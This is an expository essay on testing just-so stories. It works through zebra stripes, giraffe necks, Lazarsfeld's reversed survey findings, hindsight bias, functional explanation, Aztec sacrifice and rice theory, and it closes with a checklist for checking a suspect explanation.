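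Many just-so stories are how-possibly explanations presented as how-actually ones. The feeding story about the giraffe was a reasonable how-possibly explanation from the start, but Kipling's tale of the camel does not qualify as one.

### Stories that show where to look

A how-possibly explanation can also help researchers find the evidence they lack. *In defence of story-telling*, by the philosophers Currie and Sterelny, makes this case for narratives, which it defines as explanations that trace the sequence of causes that led to a particular thing.

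They distinguish idle speculation from productive speculation. One idle speculation is that sauropods, the huge long-necked dinosaurs, regulated their body heat in one way when young and in another as adults. This would solve some puzzles about how sauropods lived, but it has not led to further research. In a more productive case, researchers built a computer model of a sauropod, guessing at its muscles. The model predicted a particular gait, and fossil footprints matched it. Without the model, nobody would have known that those footprints were evidence about sauropod muscles.

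Currie and Sterelny also argue that a narrative has to fit everything else we know about the period, which rules out far more stories than people expect. They apply this to a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis of how punishment helped human cooperation to evolve. Punishing a cheat alone is dangerous, so in the model people punish only when enough others are willing to join in. The model is internally consistent, but it requires people to signal their willingness and understand other people's signals. Currie and Sterelny expect such skills to evolve only in groups that already cooperate a good deal. The problem appears only when someone puts the steps in order. Punishment would have to come early, to make cooperation possible, but also late, because it depends on skills that cooperation produces.

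Currie and Sterelny's favourite example is less convincing. The Lewis chessmen are medieval pieces, mostly of walrus ivory, found on a Scottish island. The writer Nancy Marie Brown suggests that they were made by Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic carver mentioned in a saga. This fits what historians know about the ivory trade, the scarcity of skilled carvers and the tastes of Margret's bishop. Currie and Sterelny admit that it is far from certain. Many scholars think the pieces came from Trondheim in Norway, which also had carvers and a supply of walrus ivory. The historical background narrows the candidates to a few, but it isn't enough to identify the right one. Currie and Sterelny suggest analysing the ivory chemically, but ivory from Greenland could have reached either Iceland or Trondheim. An unfinished piece in the remains of a workshop would be much better evidence.

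### Three kinds of evidence

Olson and Arroyo-Santos offer biologists a more systematic way to move from a plausible story to a well-supported one. They divide research on adaptation into three approaches, each of which depends on an assumption it cannot test.

| Approach | What biologists do | What they have to assume | What can check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across species | See whether unrelated species in similar conditions have similar traits | Selection within populations produced the pattern | Studies of living populations |
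| Variation within a population | Measure how a trait varies, whether offspring inherit it, and whether it affects survival or reproduction | The same processes shaped whole groups of species over millions of years | Comparison across species |
| Optimality models | Calculate which design would work best, and compare it with the real one | Only selection would produce such a close match | Evidence that other designs could have developed but would do worse |

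Fins are their example of a case with all three. Fish, whales and squid have fins and streamlined bodies, as did the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs, although these groups are not closely related. Goldfish breeds vary in their fins and body shape, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how well the fish swim. The physics of fluids explains why some shapes move through water more easily. Someone could question any one of these findings, but it is hard to think of another explanation that accounts for all of them.

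The need for more than one approach is clearer when the evidence is a gap. Suppose biologists plot the leg bones of many species and find none that are both very long and very thin. Selection may eliminate such legs because they break, or embryos may be unable to grow them. The graph would look the same either way. Breeding animals for longer and thinner legs could distinguish the two explanations, because if selection is responsible, the legs should grow but perform badly.

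Of the three approaches, only comparison gives direct evidence about whether a trait arose for its current use, though population studies and models can show that the trait is useful now. However, biologists can't compare species if only one has the trait, can't study variation if every member of the species has it in the same form, and can't breed people for experiments. Olson and Arroyo-Santos say these limits are why researchers still argue about human language and the female orgasm. The main obstacle in these cases is the lack of variation, which would remain even if the traits had evolved recently.

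### Why zebras have stripes

Biologists have suggested that stripes hide zebras from lions, confuse lions during a chase, keep zebras cool, help them recognise one another, or protect them from biting flies. For more than a century, these were mostly rival stories to explain a pattern biologists already knew about.

In 2014 Tim Caro and colleagues compared all of these explanations for stripes at once. They scored the stripes of seven species of zebras, horses and asses, and their subspecies, and mapped where each lives. They then checked whether striping was correlated with predators, heat, woodland, group size or conditions that suit biting flies, allowing for the tendency of close relatives to look alike. Most measures of striping were higher where the climate suits horseflies for more of the year. They found no consistent support for the other explanations.

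A year later, Brenda Larison and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing plains zebras with one another. Of 29 environmental variables, temperature best predicted how heavily striped the zebras were across 16 populations. They found no link with lions or with tsetse flies, another kind of biting fly. Many things, including some insects and diseases, tend to be more common in warm places, so temperature might be a sign of the real cause, and maps alone could not show whether it was.

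Experiments can test such explanations, at least in part. Caro's team watched horseflies around zebras and horses at a farm in Britain, and published the results in 2019. The flies came near both equally often, but landed on the zebras only about a quarter as often. Video showed that they failed to slow down as they approached the zebras, so many bumped into them or flew past. The researchers then dressed horses in black, white and striped coats. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coats, but the horses' uncovered heads attracted about as many flies whichever coat they wore. This rules out some other reason for the flies to avoid those horses, such as their smell.

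Japanese researchers found something similar in 2019 with six black cows. They observed each cow with black and white stripes, with black stripes only, and with no paint. The cows had about half as many biting flies on them when they had black and white stripes. The researchers included the black stripes to check whether the paint itself kept flies away.

Rival explanations did worse when researchers tested them. Gábor Horváth and colleagues covered water-filled barrels with striped, grey, black or white hides and left them in the sun for several months. The striped barrels stayed no cooler than the grey ones. Barrels can't sweat as zebras do, so the result doesn't rule out every form of the cooling explanation. Amanda Melin and colleagues calculated what lions and hyenas can see, and found that the stripes blur together beyond about 50 metres in daylight. The stripes are therefore unlikely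 to hide a zebra at a distance, although they might still confuse a lion that is close.

The fly explanation now has good comparative and experimental support, and it has survived tests that it could have failed. But the three species of zebra are close relatives, so bold stripes may have evolved only once, and the comparison across species contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. In 2022 Kaia Tombak and colleagues found that flies avoided wide and narrow stripes equally, so flies may not explain why stripes differ from place to place. The evidence from within populations is the weakest. To strengthen it, researchers would need to show that wild zebras with more effective stripes catch fewer diseases from flies or raise more foals.

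Bold striping is nearly as unusual as upright walking, yet researchers have learned a great deal about it because they can compare living animals with different degrees of striping and can put striped coats on horses. They can't test long necks in the same way, because an animal's neck can't be lengthened for an experiment.

### Why giraffes have long necks

In 1996 Robert Simmons and Lue Scheepers challenged the usual feeding story. They pointed out that giraffes often feed from low shrubs in the dry season, when competition for food should be fiercest, and that females spend more than half their feeding time with their necks horizontal. Males fight by swinging their heads at each other, and those with larger necks tend to win and have more access to females. Simmons and Scheepers proposed that this combat had made necks long.

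In a 2007 study in South Africa, Elissa Cameron and Johan du Toit tested part of the feeding explanation. Giraffes there get more leaf per bite high in a tree. This might be because smaller animals strip the lower branches, or because trees put more leaves at the top. To find out, the researchers fenced off individual acacias for a growing season. Shoots on the fenced trees had similar amounts of leaf at every height, while lower shoots on the unfenced trees had less. So smaller animals do remove the lower leaves, and giraffes gain by feeding above the reach of these animals. The experiment shows that height helps giraffes feed now, but not that this advantage is why their long necks evolved.

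The combat explanation implies that males should have bigger necks for their body size than females do. Graham Mitchell and colleagues measured 17 males and 21 females in 2009 and found no difference in neck length or weight between males and females of the same body mass. Fully grown males have heavier necks, but they are also much heavier animals. In 2024 Douglas Cavener and colleagues used photographs of Masai giraffes to compare the sexes and reported that females have proportionally longer necks, while males have wider necks and longer front legs. They suggested that females needed the extra reach to get enough food for pregnancy and nursing.

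This is some evidence against the idea that combat made necks long, though it fits the idea that combat made them thick. Length and thickness may have different explanations, which people overlook when they treat "the neck" as one trait. The female-feeding explanation is also partly an accommodation, since it starts from the difference it explains. It needs a new prediction, such as that longer-necked females raise more calves than other females of the same size.

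Fossils have added detail but haven't settled why giraffes have long necks. Melinda Danowitz and colleagues examined 71 neck bones from 11 species, including the giraffe and the okapi, its short-necked living relative. They found that the bones lengthened in stages, first towards the head and later towards the body, and that some lengthening began before the giraffe family appeared. In 2022 Shi-Qi Wang and colleagues described *Discokeryx*, a giraffe relative that lived in China about 17 million years ago. It had a thick disc of bone on its head and heavily reinforced neck joints, which suggest that males butted heads. This is good evidence that fighting shaped necks in this group, but *Discokeryx* did not have a long neck, and butting more obviously favours a sturdy neck than a long one.

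Other proposals are that height helps giraffes to see predators and that their shape helps them to keep cool. Pumping blood up to such a high head takes a lot of energy. Using an optimality model, Edward Snelling and Roger Seymour recently calculated that the heart of an animal with a giraffe's neck and an antelope's shorter legs would use about 21 per cent of the animal's energy, compared with 16 per cent in a real giraffe. Long legs therefore take less energy than a long neck to add the same height, because they raise the heart along with the head. This makes the long neck more puzzling if height was all that mattered, although an animal with long legs and a short neck would have trouble drinking.

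Several kinds of evidence could decide between feeding and combat. Researchers could follow wild giraffes for many years, measure them from photographs, and use DNA to identify the fathers of calves. Body size would complicate the results, since big giraffes tend to have long necks and may do well for other reasons. A standard way to separate the two is to fit an equation such as:

$$w = a + \beta_N N + \beta_B B$$

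Here $w$ is an animal's number of surviving offspring relative to the average, $N$ is neck length, $B$ is body size and $a$ is a constant. The number $\beta_N$ estimates how much a longer neck helps among animals of the same size. The feeding hypothesis predicts that $\beta_N$ will be positive in both sexes, or at least in females, and highest in droughts. The combat hypothesis predicts that it will be positive in males, because males with longer necks would father more calves. If both hypotheses are true, the two effects could be compared.

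That would still be evidence about living giraffes, whose necks may be under different pressures than their ancestors' necks were. The most useful evidence about the past would be a large set of fossils from a species with a neck of intermediate length, in which researchers could tell males from females. If combat started the lengthening, male necks should have lengthened first, or more. If feeding did, the necks of both sexes should have lengthened together, and wear and chemical traces on their teeth should show that they were eating leaves from trees at the time.

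## Explanations of social behaviour that would fit the opposite result

Customs and opinions can be easier to study than the necks of extinct giraffes, because researchers can often watch people and ask them questions. But everyone already has many ideas about why people behave as they do, so it is easy to find an explanation even for a false result.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this on his own readers in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, which drew on War Department research on the attitudes of more than half a million soldiers, according to the Social Science Research Council. Some people thought such surveys only proved the obvious at great expense. Lazarsfeld therefore listed six findings and said after each why nobody should have needed a survey to discover it.

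Surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War found that men from cities were usually in better spirits than men from the countryside, and that men were keener to go home after Germany surrendered than while the fighting lasted. "The American Soldier: An Expository Review" (Lazarsfeld, 1949) first presents both findings in reverse, with plausible explanations: country people were more used to hardship, and nobody wants to be killed.

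Lazarsfeld then revealed that the surveys had found the reverse. City men were in better spirits, and men were keener to go home *after* Germany surrendered. These results are just as easy to explain. City men were used to crowds and to taking orders from a boss. Men who had put up with the army during the war in Europe saw less reason to stay once they had won it.

He pointed out that readers would have called the real results obvious as well if he had given those first. Since people can react in almost any way, researchers have to find out which reactions are common and under what conditions. (He said that every statement on his list was the direct opposite of the truth, which was a slight exaggeration. One was that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the Pacific islands, and the surveys had found no difference.)

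The trick does not prove that the explanations are false. Country men probably were more used to hardship, and it may have helped them, but city men may have had a bigger advantage. Neither explanation gives a way to tell beforehand which advantage would be bigger, so the storyteller waits for the result and then mentions the advantage that fits.

### Common sense as an explanation

Duncan Watts, a sociologist trained in engineering, retells Lazarsfeld's trick in the preface to his book *Everything Is Obvious* (2011). In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, he calls common sense "the mythology" of the social world and compares it to explaining thunder as the gods fighting. Social Science Space's *The human paradox that is common sense* (2011) reports that he is puzzled that people think rocket science is hard but expect problems about people to be a matter of common sense.

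One of his examples is the fame of the *Mona Lisa*, which people put down to the smile, the dreamlike background or Leonardo's genius. But listing these features only describes the painting, and if another portrait had become the most famous in the world, people would have listed that one's features instead. The *Mona Lisa* was much less famous before a thief took it from the Louvre in 1911 and newspapers around the world printed its picture.

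In an experiment published in 2006, Watts, Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds used pop songs to do something like rerunning the history of art. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people on a website. Some people chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", and each person could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

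Listeners who chose independently ranked the song "Lockdown" 26th out of 48. Among listeners who could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, it came first in one group and 40th in another. A critic who knew only one of these results could have explained it by the song's tune or mood, whichever result it was. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. An explanation based on quality could therefore be partly right, but it could not explain why "Lockdown" came first in one group and 40th in another.

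Watts (2014) argues in *Common sense and sociological explanations* that sociologists confuse understandability with causality in many of their explanations of why people act as they do. An account of someone's motives can make an action understandable without showing that those motives caused it. He says that sociologists who want causal explanations should worry less about making sense of people and more about making predictions. He expects their explanations to become less intuitively satisfying as they become more scientific.

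Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, took Watts to mean that trying to understand people from their own point of view is a waste of time. Watts replied that he had not meant to imply this. He seems right that understanding what people want is a good way to think of hypotheses, but that it is a mistake to treat the feeling of understanding as a test of them. Successful prediction isn't quite enough to establish an explanation either, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

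### Knowing how it turned out

Lazarsfeld's readers knew the supposed result before they judged whether it was obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the result in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). His participants read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included facts in favour of each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, for example, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics.

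Fischhoff offered four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

In one version of the experiment, people who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. People who had heard that the British won gave them 57 per cent, and those who had heard that the Gurkhas won gave them 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions, using four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who had heard an outcome rated it more probable than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

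The outcome also changed which facts people considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of participants rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. The officers' caution helps to explain a British victory, and people who had a defeat to explain turned to other facts in the passage.

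Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won might conclude that mountain fighters are more formidable than the passage suggests. So in another experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers still gave the reported outcome an extra 9.2 points on average. Students asked to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. Both questions were about what people would think without knowing the outcome, so learning from it can't justify these errors.

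Fischhoff concluded that hindsight makes people test their theories too weakly. People who find most past events unsurprising have little reason to revise the theories that supposedly led them to expect those events.

FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference between the groups among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The other failure also concerns hindsight and depressive symptoms, and may come from the same project.

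Studies of how people judge research findings are closer to Lazarsfeld's case. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and told only some of them the results. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur. Chen and colleagues repeated this with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Another review called *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports that hindsight had featured in more than 800 papers by then. The bias therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain when people read about a war they have never heard of.

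A 1995 study by Wong came closest to turning Lazarsfeld's trick into an experiment. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), Wong's participants read descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study, they saw either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation made the results seem more obvious.

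Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with 112 online workers and 166 students, and found little sign that hearing a result, or an explanation of it, made it less surprising. But they had asked everyone to explain the opposite result before rating their surprise, and they suspect that this removed the bias. That would fit the other studies, but to test it they would have needed a group that skipped this step.

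### An explanation that outlives its evidence

People who have explained a result may go on believing it after the evidence for it is withdrawn. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of how willing he was to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker in the version given to half the students and the cautious one in the version given to the rest.

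The students easily explained whichever pattern they received. Some wrote that a good firefighter braves danger to save people while a bad one stands by, and others wrote that a good firefighter weighs the risks before acting. The researchers then told many of the students that the cases were fictitious, that other students had received the opposite pattern, and that the researchers themselves did not know the true relationship.

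In a second experiment, with 60 students, the researchers asked only some of them to write an explanation. Afterwards, all the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. The table gives the first percentage minus the second, so a positive number means that the students thought risk-takers made better firefighters:

| Condition | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
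|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not withdrawn | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Explained, then evidence withdrawn | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| No explanation, evidence withdrawn | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Withdrawing the evidence left two thirds of the gap among students who had written an explanation and about half among those who had not. If the withdrawal had worked completely, the gap in the last two rows would have been about zero. Writing an explanation did not make a statistically significant difference on this measure alone, but it did when the researchers combined this measure with two others. Each figure in the table is an average of only ten students.

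Anderson and colleagues say that beliefs in their first experiment, which used 70 students, survived "virtually intact" after they withdrew the evidence. That is too strong, because the gap on the same measure fell from 66 points to 37. But one student in the risk-taking condition warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", when other students in the same experiment already believed that it was negative.

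The researchers acknowledge that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after losing the evidence that prompted it. The two cases might lead a student to think of a good reason why caution matters, and that reason could hold even if the cases were invented. This could justify any one student's belief, but not the beliefs of both groups. Students found reasons for whichever pattern they saw, so the ease of finding reasons doesn't show whether a pattern is real.

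Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, used the firefighters again with 366 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means that risk-takers are much more successful, the average belief started at 4.26. It rose to 5.55 after people read an invented study in favour of risk-taking and fell only to 5.10 when they learned that the study was invented, so about two thirds of the shift remained. Everyone read the version in favour of risk-taking, so the experiment didn't test whether the opposite belief would also persist.

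*Debunking*, a broader meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, similarly found that misinformation was harder to correct when people had thought of reasons to support it.

Siebert and Siebert also tried to undo the beliefs that had persisted in 251 people. Those who read three arguments in favour of cautious firefighters returned to about where they had started. Those who had to think of such arguments themselves moved less than halfway back. The first result is encouraging, but the three arguments had no more evidence behind them than the belief they were meant to remove, so one story may simply have cancelled out the other.

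### Explaining a custom by its benefits

One style of explanation in social science is open to the same abuse. The Hopi of Arizona hold ceremonies to bring rain. The American sociologist Robert Merton suggested that, whether or not the ceremonies affect the weather, they bring scattered members of the group together and strengthen their sense of belonging. Someone who gives a *functional explanation* goes further and claims that the custom exists *because* of such a benefit.

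Explanations that appeal to a custom's benefits are easy to invent, since almost any custom benefits somebody. If the Hopi had no ceremonies, someone could say that this saved their strength for farming or gave scattered families fewer chances to quarrel.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster set out what a functional explanation has to establish. For a custom to exist because of its benefit to a group, five things must be true:

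1. The custom produces the effect in question.
2. The effect is good for the group.
3. The people who follow the custom do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise that the custom produces it.
5. The effect keeps the custom going, through some causal process that runs through the group.

The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from ordinary ones. If the Hopi held the ceremonies to feel united, their intention would explain the custom. Elster mainly objects that social scientists typically show that a custom has a benefit and take the fifth condition for granted.

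Natural selection can make a trait common because of its benefits, and competition can do something similar for business practices. Suppose a few shops happen to follow a pricing rule that raises their profits, although the owners have never noticed the connection. These shops expand while others close, and the rule becomes common because it is profitable. It is much less clear what would make a ceremony die out among people it failed to unite.

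Elster especially criticised Marxists who explained the actions of the state by the interests of capitalists. They could say that a government that cuts wages serves those interests directly, and that one that raises wages serves them in the long run by preventing a revolution. Elster objected that a writer who is free to choose the time span can nearly always find some way in which an institution is good for capitalism.

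The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's use of functional explanation, replied that Elster was asking for too much. Cohen agreed that some mechanism must connect the benefit to the custom, but thought that people can have good reason to accept the explanation before they know the mechanism. He argued that naturalists were entitled to believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even before Darwin explained how such a trait could arise.

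Cohen also answered the worry that a functional explanation puts the effect before the cause. In his account, the ceremony's *actual* benefit doesn't explain why people began to hold it. What explains it is an earlier fact about the society, that a ceremony *would* unite it. If $X$ is the custom and $B$ the benefit, the general claim has the form:

$$(X \to B) \to X$$

If the custom would bring a society the benefit, the society develops the custom. Researchers can test this kind of law by comparing societies to see whether the custom appears where it would bring the benefit and is missing where it would not.

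Elster objected that a third factor can produce such a pattern. Suppose that frequent enemy raids make people hold assemblies to plan their defence, and also make them more readily united by assemblies. Assemblies will then be common exactly where they promote unity, even though people hold them to plan their defence.

Cohen seems right that a functional explanation can be well supported before anyone knows the mechanism. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain long before they knew how. That evidence came from comparing patients who took aspirin with patients who didn't. A functional explanation with neither a known mechanism nor a comparison behind it is therefore a just-so story, and Cohen's defence doesn't cover it.

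### Did the Aztecs sacrifice people for meat?

In 1977 the anthropologist Michael Harner proposed a functional explanation of Aztec human sacrifice. The Aztecs had no cattle, sheep or pigs, and their main domestic animals were turkeys and dogs. Harner argued that meat ran short as the population of central Mexico grew and wild game became scarce, and that sacrifice relieved the shortage because people ate the victims' arms and legs. He cited an estimate of 250,000 victims a year, about 1 per cent of a population of 25 million.

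Many historians think that both figures are far too high, but they are useful for checking whether the benefit existed. Suppose each victim's limbs provided 10 kilograms of meat. Shared equally, the annual supply would have been:

$$\frac{250{,}000 \times 10 \text{ kg}}{25{,}000{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ kg per person}$$

Meat is about one fifth protein, so this is 20 grams of protein per person a year, and an adult needs roughly 50 grams a day. If only a tenth of the population ate the meat, each of them would have received about four days' worth of protein a year. Harner's explanation therefore probably doesn't meet Elster's second condition, that the effect is good for the group.

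Bernard Ortiz de Montellano made this objection in *Science* in 1978, along with several others. He argued that the Aztecs got enough protein from maize, beans, other crops and lake wildlife, and that conquered peoples sent them large amounts of food as tribute. Human flesh went mainly to people of high rank, who were least likely to go hungry.

He also pointed out that the Aztecs ate the most human flesh around harvest time. This is his most useful objection, because a response to hunger should peak when people are hungry. A defender may be right that the Aztecs had the most captives then because they fought their wars after the harvest, when farmers were free to fight, but the meat would still have arrived when people needed it least.

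Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, objected that a shortage of meat could not explain the form the sacrifices took. He was reviewing a book by Marvin Harris, who had popularised Harner's idea. The Aztecs dressed some victims as gods, killed them at the tops of pyramids on set days of the calendar, and believed that the gods needed the blood. Sahlins thought the sacrifices belonged to a whole religious and political system, which Harris had treated as a cover for something practical. Gould and Lewontin sided with Sahlins in their 1979 paper.

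The Aztecs' sincere belief in their gods doesn't rule out a practical origin for their religious system, so this objection is weaker than it may seem. But the objection does show how much Harner's explanation leaves unexplained. According to Spanish accounts, the torsos were fed to the animals in the ruler's zoo, which would be strange if meat was scarce, as Harner argued.

Harner suggested that the prospect of meat encouraged men to become warriors and take captives. This would meet the spirit of Elster's demand for a mechanism, but the men's own desires would then explain the sacrifices, without any need for an unintended benefit. However, Bernardino de Sahagún, a friar who recorded the accounts of Aztec elders in the sixteenth century, wrote that a captor did not eat the flesh of his own captive because it would have been like eating himself. The captor's relatives could eat it, so meat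 might have been some incentive, but the rule makes little sense if men took captives mainly to get meat.

Another test came in 1521, when the Spanish besieged the Aztec capital and its people starved. Bernal Díaz, a Spanish soldier, reported that the Aztecs dug up roots and stripped the bark from trees but did not eat their own dead. He was not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to invent his enemies' restraint. If he was right, rules about who could be eaten mattered more than hunger.

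Harner could still argue, following Cohen, that the pattern across societies supports him even if the mechanism is uncertain. Harris compared the Aztecs with the Incas, who had llamas and guinea pigs and did not eat their sacrificial victims. But the two empires also differed in religion, government and much else, so this one comparison can't show that livestock made the difference. Like the Aztecs, the Maya lived in large numbers without livestock, and there is no good evidence that they ate people on the scale Harner proposed for the Aztecs.

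Harris had earlier explained why Hindus do not eat cattle, also by pointing to the benefits. Oxen pull ploughs, cows produce oxen, and a family that ate its cow in a famine could not farm afterwards. The two explanations don't contradict each other, since living cattle are useful in ways that captives were not. But a theory that can explain both eating meat and refusing it has to predict when people will do each.

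### Rice, wheat and relying on other people

The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and his colleagues gave a social explanation more chance to be proved wrong. According to their *rice theory*, a history of growing rice makes a culture more interdependent, meaning that people think of themselves more in terms of their relationships, while a history of growing wheat makes it more individualistic.

Traditional rice farming takes about twice as many hours of work as wheat farming. Families often exchanged labour at the busiest times, and because paddy fields share water, neighbours had to agree on when to flood and drain them. A family that refused to help would get no help in return. This is the kind of process Elster asked for, since it gives each family a reason to keep cooperating.

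The opposite story is easy to tell. Wheat farmers depend on rain, so they would have needed generous neighbours when it failed, while rice farmers with a reliable river could have ignored theirs. If northern China, which mostly grows wheat, had turned out to be the more interdependent half, someone would probably have proposed this explanation. The rice theory differs from Lazarsfeld's examples because its supporters committed to one direction and then looked for results that could contradict it.

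A 2014 study tested 1,162 Han Chinese students from the rice-growing south and the wheat-growing north. In one task, students saw three words, such as *train*, *bus* and *tracks*, and chose the two that belonged together. People who think in categories pair the train with the bus, while people who think in relationships pair it with the tracks. In a second task, students drew themselves and their friends as circles, and the researchers compared the sizes. In a third, students said how they would treat a friend or a stranger who had been honest or dishonest in a business deal.

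Students from rice provinces chose relationships more often than students from wheat provinces, and were more inclined to favour friends over strangers. Students from wheat provinces drew themselves about 1.5 millimetres larger than their friends on average, while students from rice provinces drew themselves and their friends about the same size.

Most of these students had never farmed, so the theory had to assume that families and schools pass on habits of thought after the farming stops. Talhelm has said that he got the idea after living in both southern and northern China and noticing that people behaved differently. A simple difference between south and north could add little support for the theory, because he had used that difference to build it.

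Other parts of the study were better tests. Richer provinces should have been more individualistic if individualism came from wealth, and interdependence should have been strongest where disease was most common if it came from the need to avoid infection by strangers. Neither explanation fitted the results as well as rice did. The study also compared students from neighbouring counties on either side of the border between the rice and wheat regions, where climate and history are more alike. Their answers differed in the way the theory predicted. If they had given the same answers, that would have counted against the theory, and differences in climate or history would have seemed a better explanation.

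In 2015 the economists Jianqing Ruan, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang reanalysed the data and argued that the link between rice and individualism did not hold when they changed the measures and the statistical model. Some provinces were also represented by only a few students. Southern and northern China differ in dialect, the strength of family clans and how often nomads invaded them. Comparing counties at the border reduces this problem, but neighbouring counties can still differ in more than their crops.

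The best way to isolate the effect of growing rice would be to assign some people to grow rice and others to grow wheat. The Chinese government in effect did this after 1949, when it set up state farms and sent people to work on them. In 2024 Talhelm and Xiawei Dong compared two of these farms in Ningxia, in northern China. The farms were 56 kilometres apart and had similar weather, but one grew rice and the other grew wheat. The workers had not chosen their crop, and residence rules made it hard to move away.

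Talhelm and Dong gave 234 people tasks like those in the 2014 study. The rice farmers drew themselves smaller relative to their friends, favoured friends over strangers more strongly, and paired more things by relationship. Climate, latitude, dialect regions and centuries of invasion can't easily explain a difference between two farms founded within living memory and an hour's drive apart. If one of those had caused the 2014 pattern, people on the two farms should have given similar answers.

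The rice theory itself was at less risk of being refuted. If the two farms had shown no difference, a defender could have said that a culture needs many generations to form, as the 2014 study seemed to imply. Only the claim that rice can change people within a generation or two would then have been refuted. Finding a difference may still strongly support the theory, even though the lack of one would have been easy to excuse, but only if the difference would have been unlikely without any effect of rice.

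How unlikely it was depends on how much two farms would differ anyway. The comparison can be written as:

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect of rice} + \text{other differences between the farms} + \text{sampling error}$$

The study covers 234 people but only one rice farm and one wheat farm. Testing more people on each farm would reduce the sampling error, but not the effect of differences between the farms other than their crop. One farm might have had a better manager, for example, or received more of its workers from the same few villages. Similarly, Barash could not have ruled out habituation by testing more bluebirds in the same way.

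A comparison of two wheat farms would help to show how large such differences usually are. Better still would be more pairs of farms. If the crop makes no difference, the rice farm in each pair has about an even chance of being the more interdependent one, so the chance of it coming out that way in all of five pairs is:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%$$

Something about rice other than shared work and water, such as the money it brings in, could still explain the interdependence. Under the theory, the habit of exchanging help matters, so researchers could look for rice farms where machines replaced that exchange early on. People there should be less interdependent than people on rice farms that kept it. If they are not, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong.

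## How to check a suspect explanation

Comparing matched farms or searching for fossil necks takes years, but you can do much of the checking by working on paper and reading published research. The steps below start with the easiest, so a weak explanation usually fails early.

1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the thing to be explained, who has it, the proposed cause, and when that cause acted. If the sentence leaves out the time or the place, a defender can later pick whichever one the evidence has spared.
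2. Check that the fact is real. Lazarsfeld's readers had no trouble explaining findings that were false.
3. Reverse the fact and try to explain the reverse by the same cause. If this is just as easy, the fact doesn't support the cause, although the cause may still be real.
4. Name the best rival. People tend to think first of another advantage, so consider a by-product, chance, and learning or culture as well. The rival also has to be definite. In *Just So Stories Are (Bad) Explanations. Functions Are Much Better Explanations*, Kurzban complains that psychologists often offer a word such as "learning" or "culture" as if it were an explanation.
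5. Find an observation on which the explanation and its rival disagree. The missing control in Barash's bluebird study would have supplied one.
6. Before looking, write down which result would count as failure. People who have already seen a result can nearly always find a sense in which they expected it.
7. Look for evidence other than the original fact, preferably of several kinds. *Getting clear on just-so stories* argues that diversity of evidence matters at least as much as quantity. This seems right, because a flaw in one kind of evidence is less likely to affect another.
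8. If a prediction fails, ask what the repaired explanation predicts that the old one did not. If the answer is nothing, the repair is an ad hoc rescue.

The first four steps may take only a few minutes. After that, most readers mainly need to find out whether researchers have already made the relevant comparison.

### Mixing false facts with true ones

It is hard to reverse a fact honestly when you know which version is true. A stricter exercise needs a helper, who lists ten findings that a supporter of the theory has not seen. The helper tosses a coin for each finding and reverses it if the coin lands tails. The supporter then uses the theory to say which findings are real. The chance of getting at least eight right by guessing is:

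$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 5.5\%$$

Someone who knows nothing about the theory should try the same list, since common sense may be enough to score eight.

Natural selection does badly at this exercise if the supporter applies it without any details. The supporter can say that selection hid a bird from predators if told that it is quiet and matches the ground, or that selection helped it to attract mates if told that the same bird is loud and brightly coloured. A more specific claim does better. If the claim is that bright feathers spread because females preferred them, the supporter should be suspicious of a report that females ignore the males' colours.

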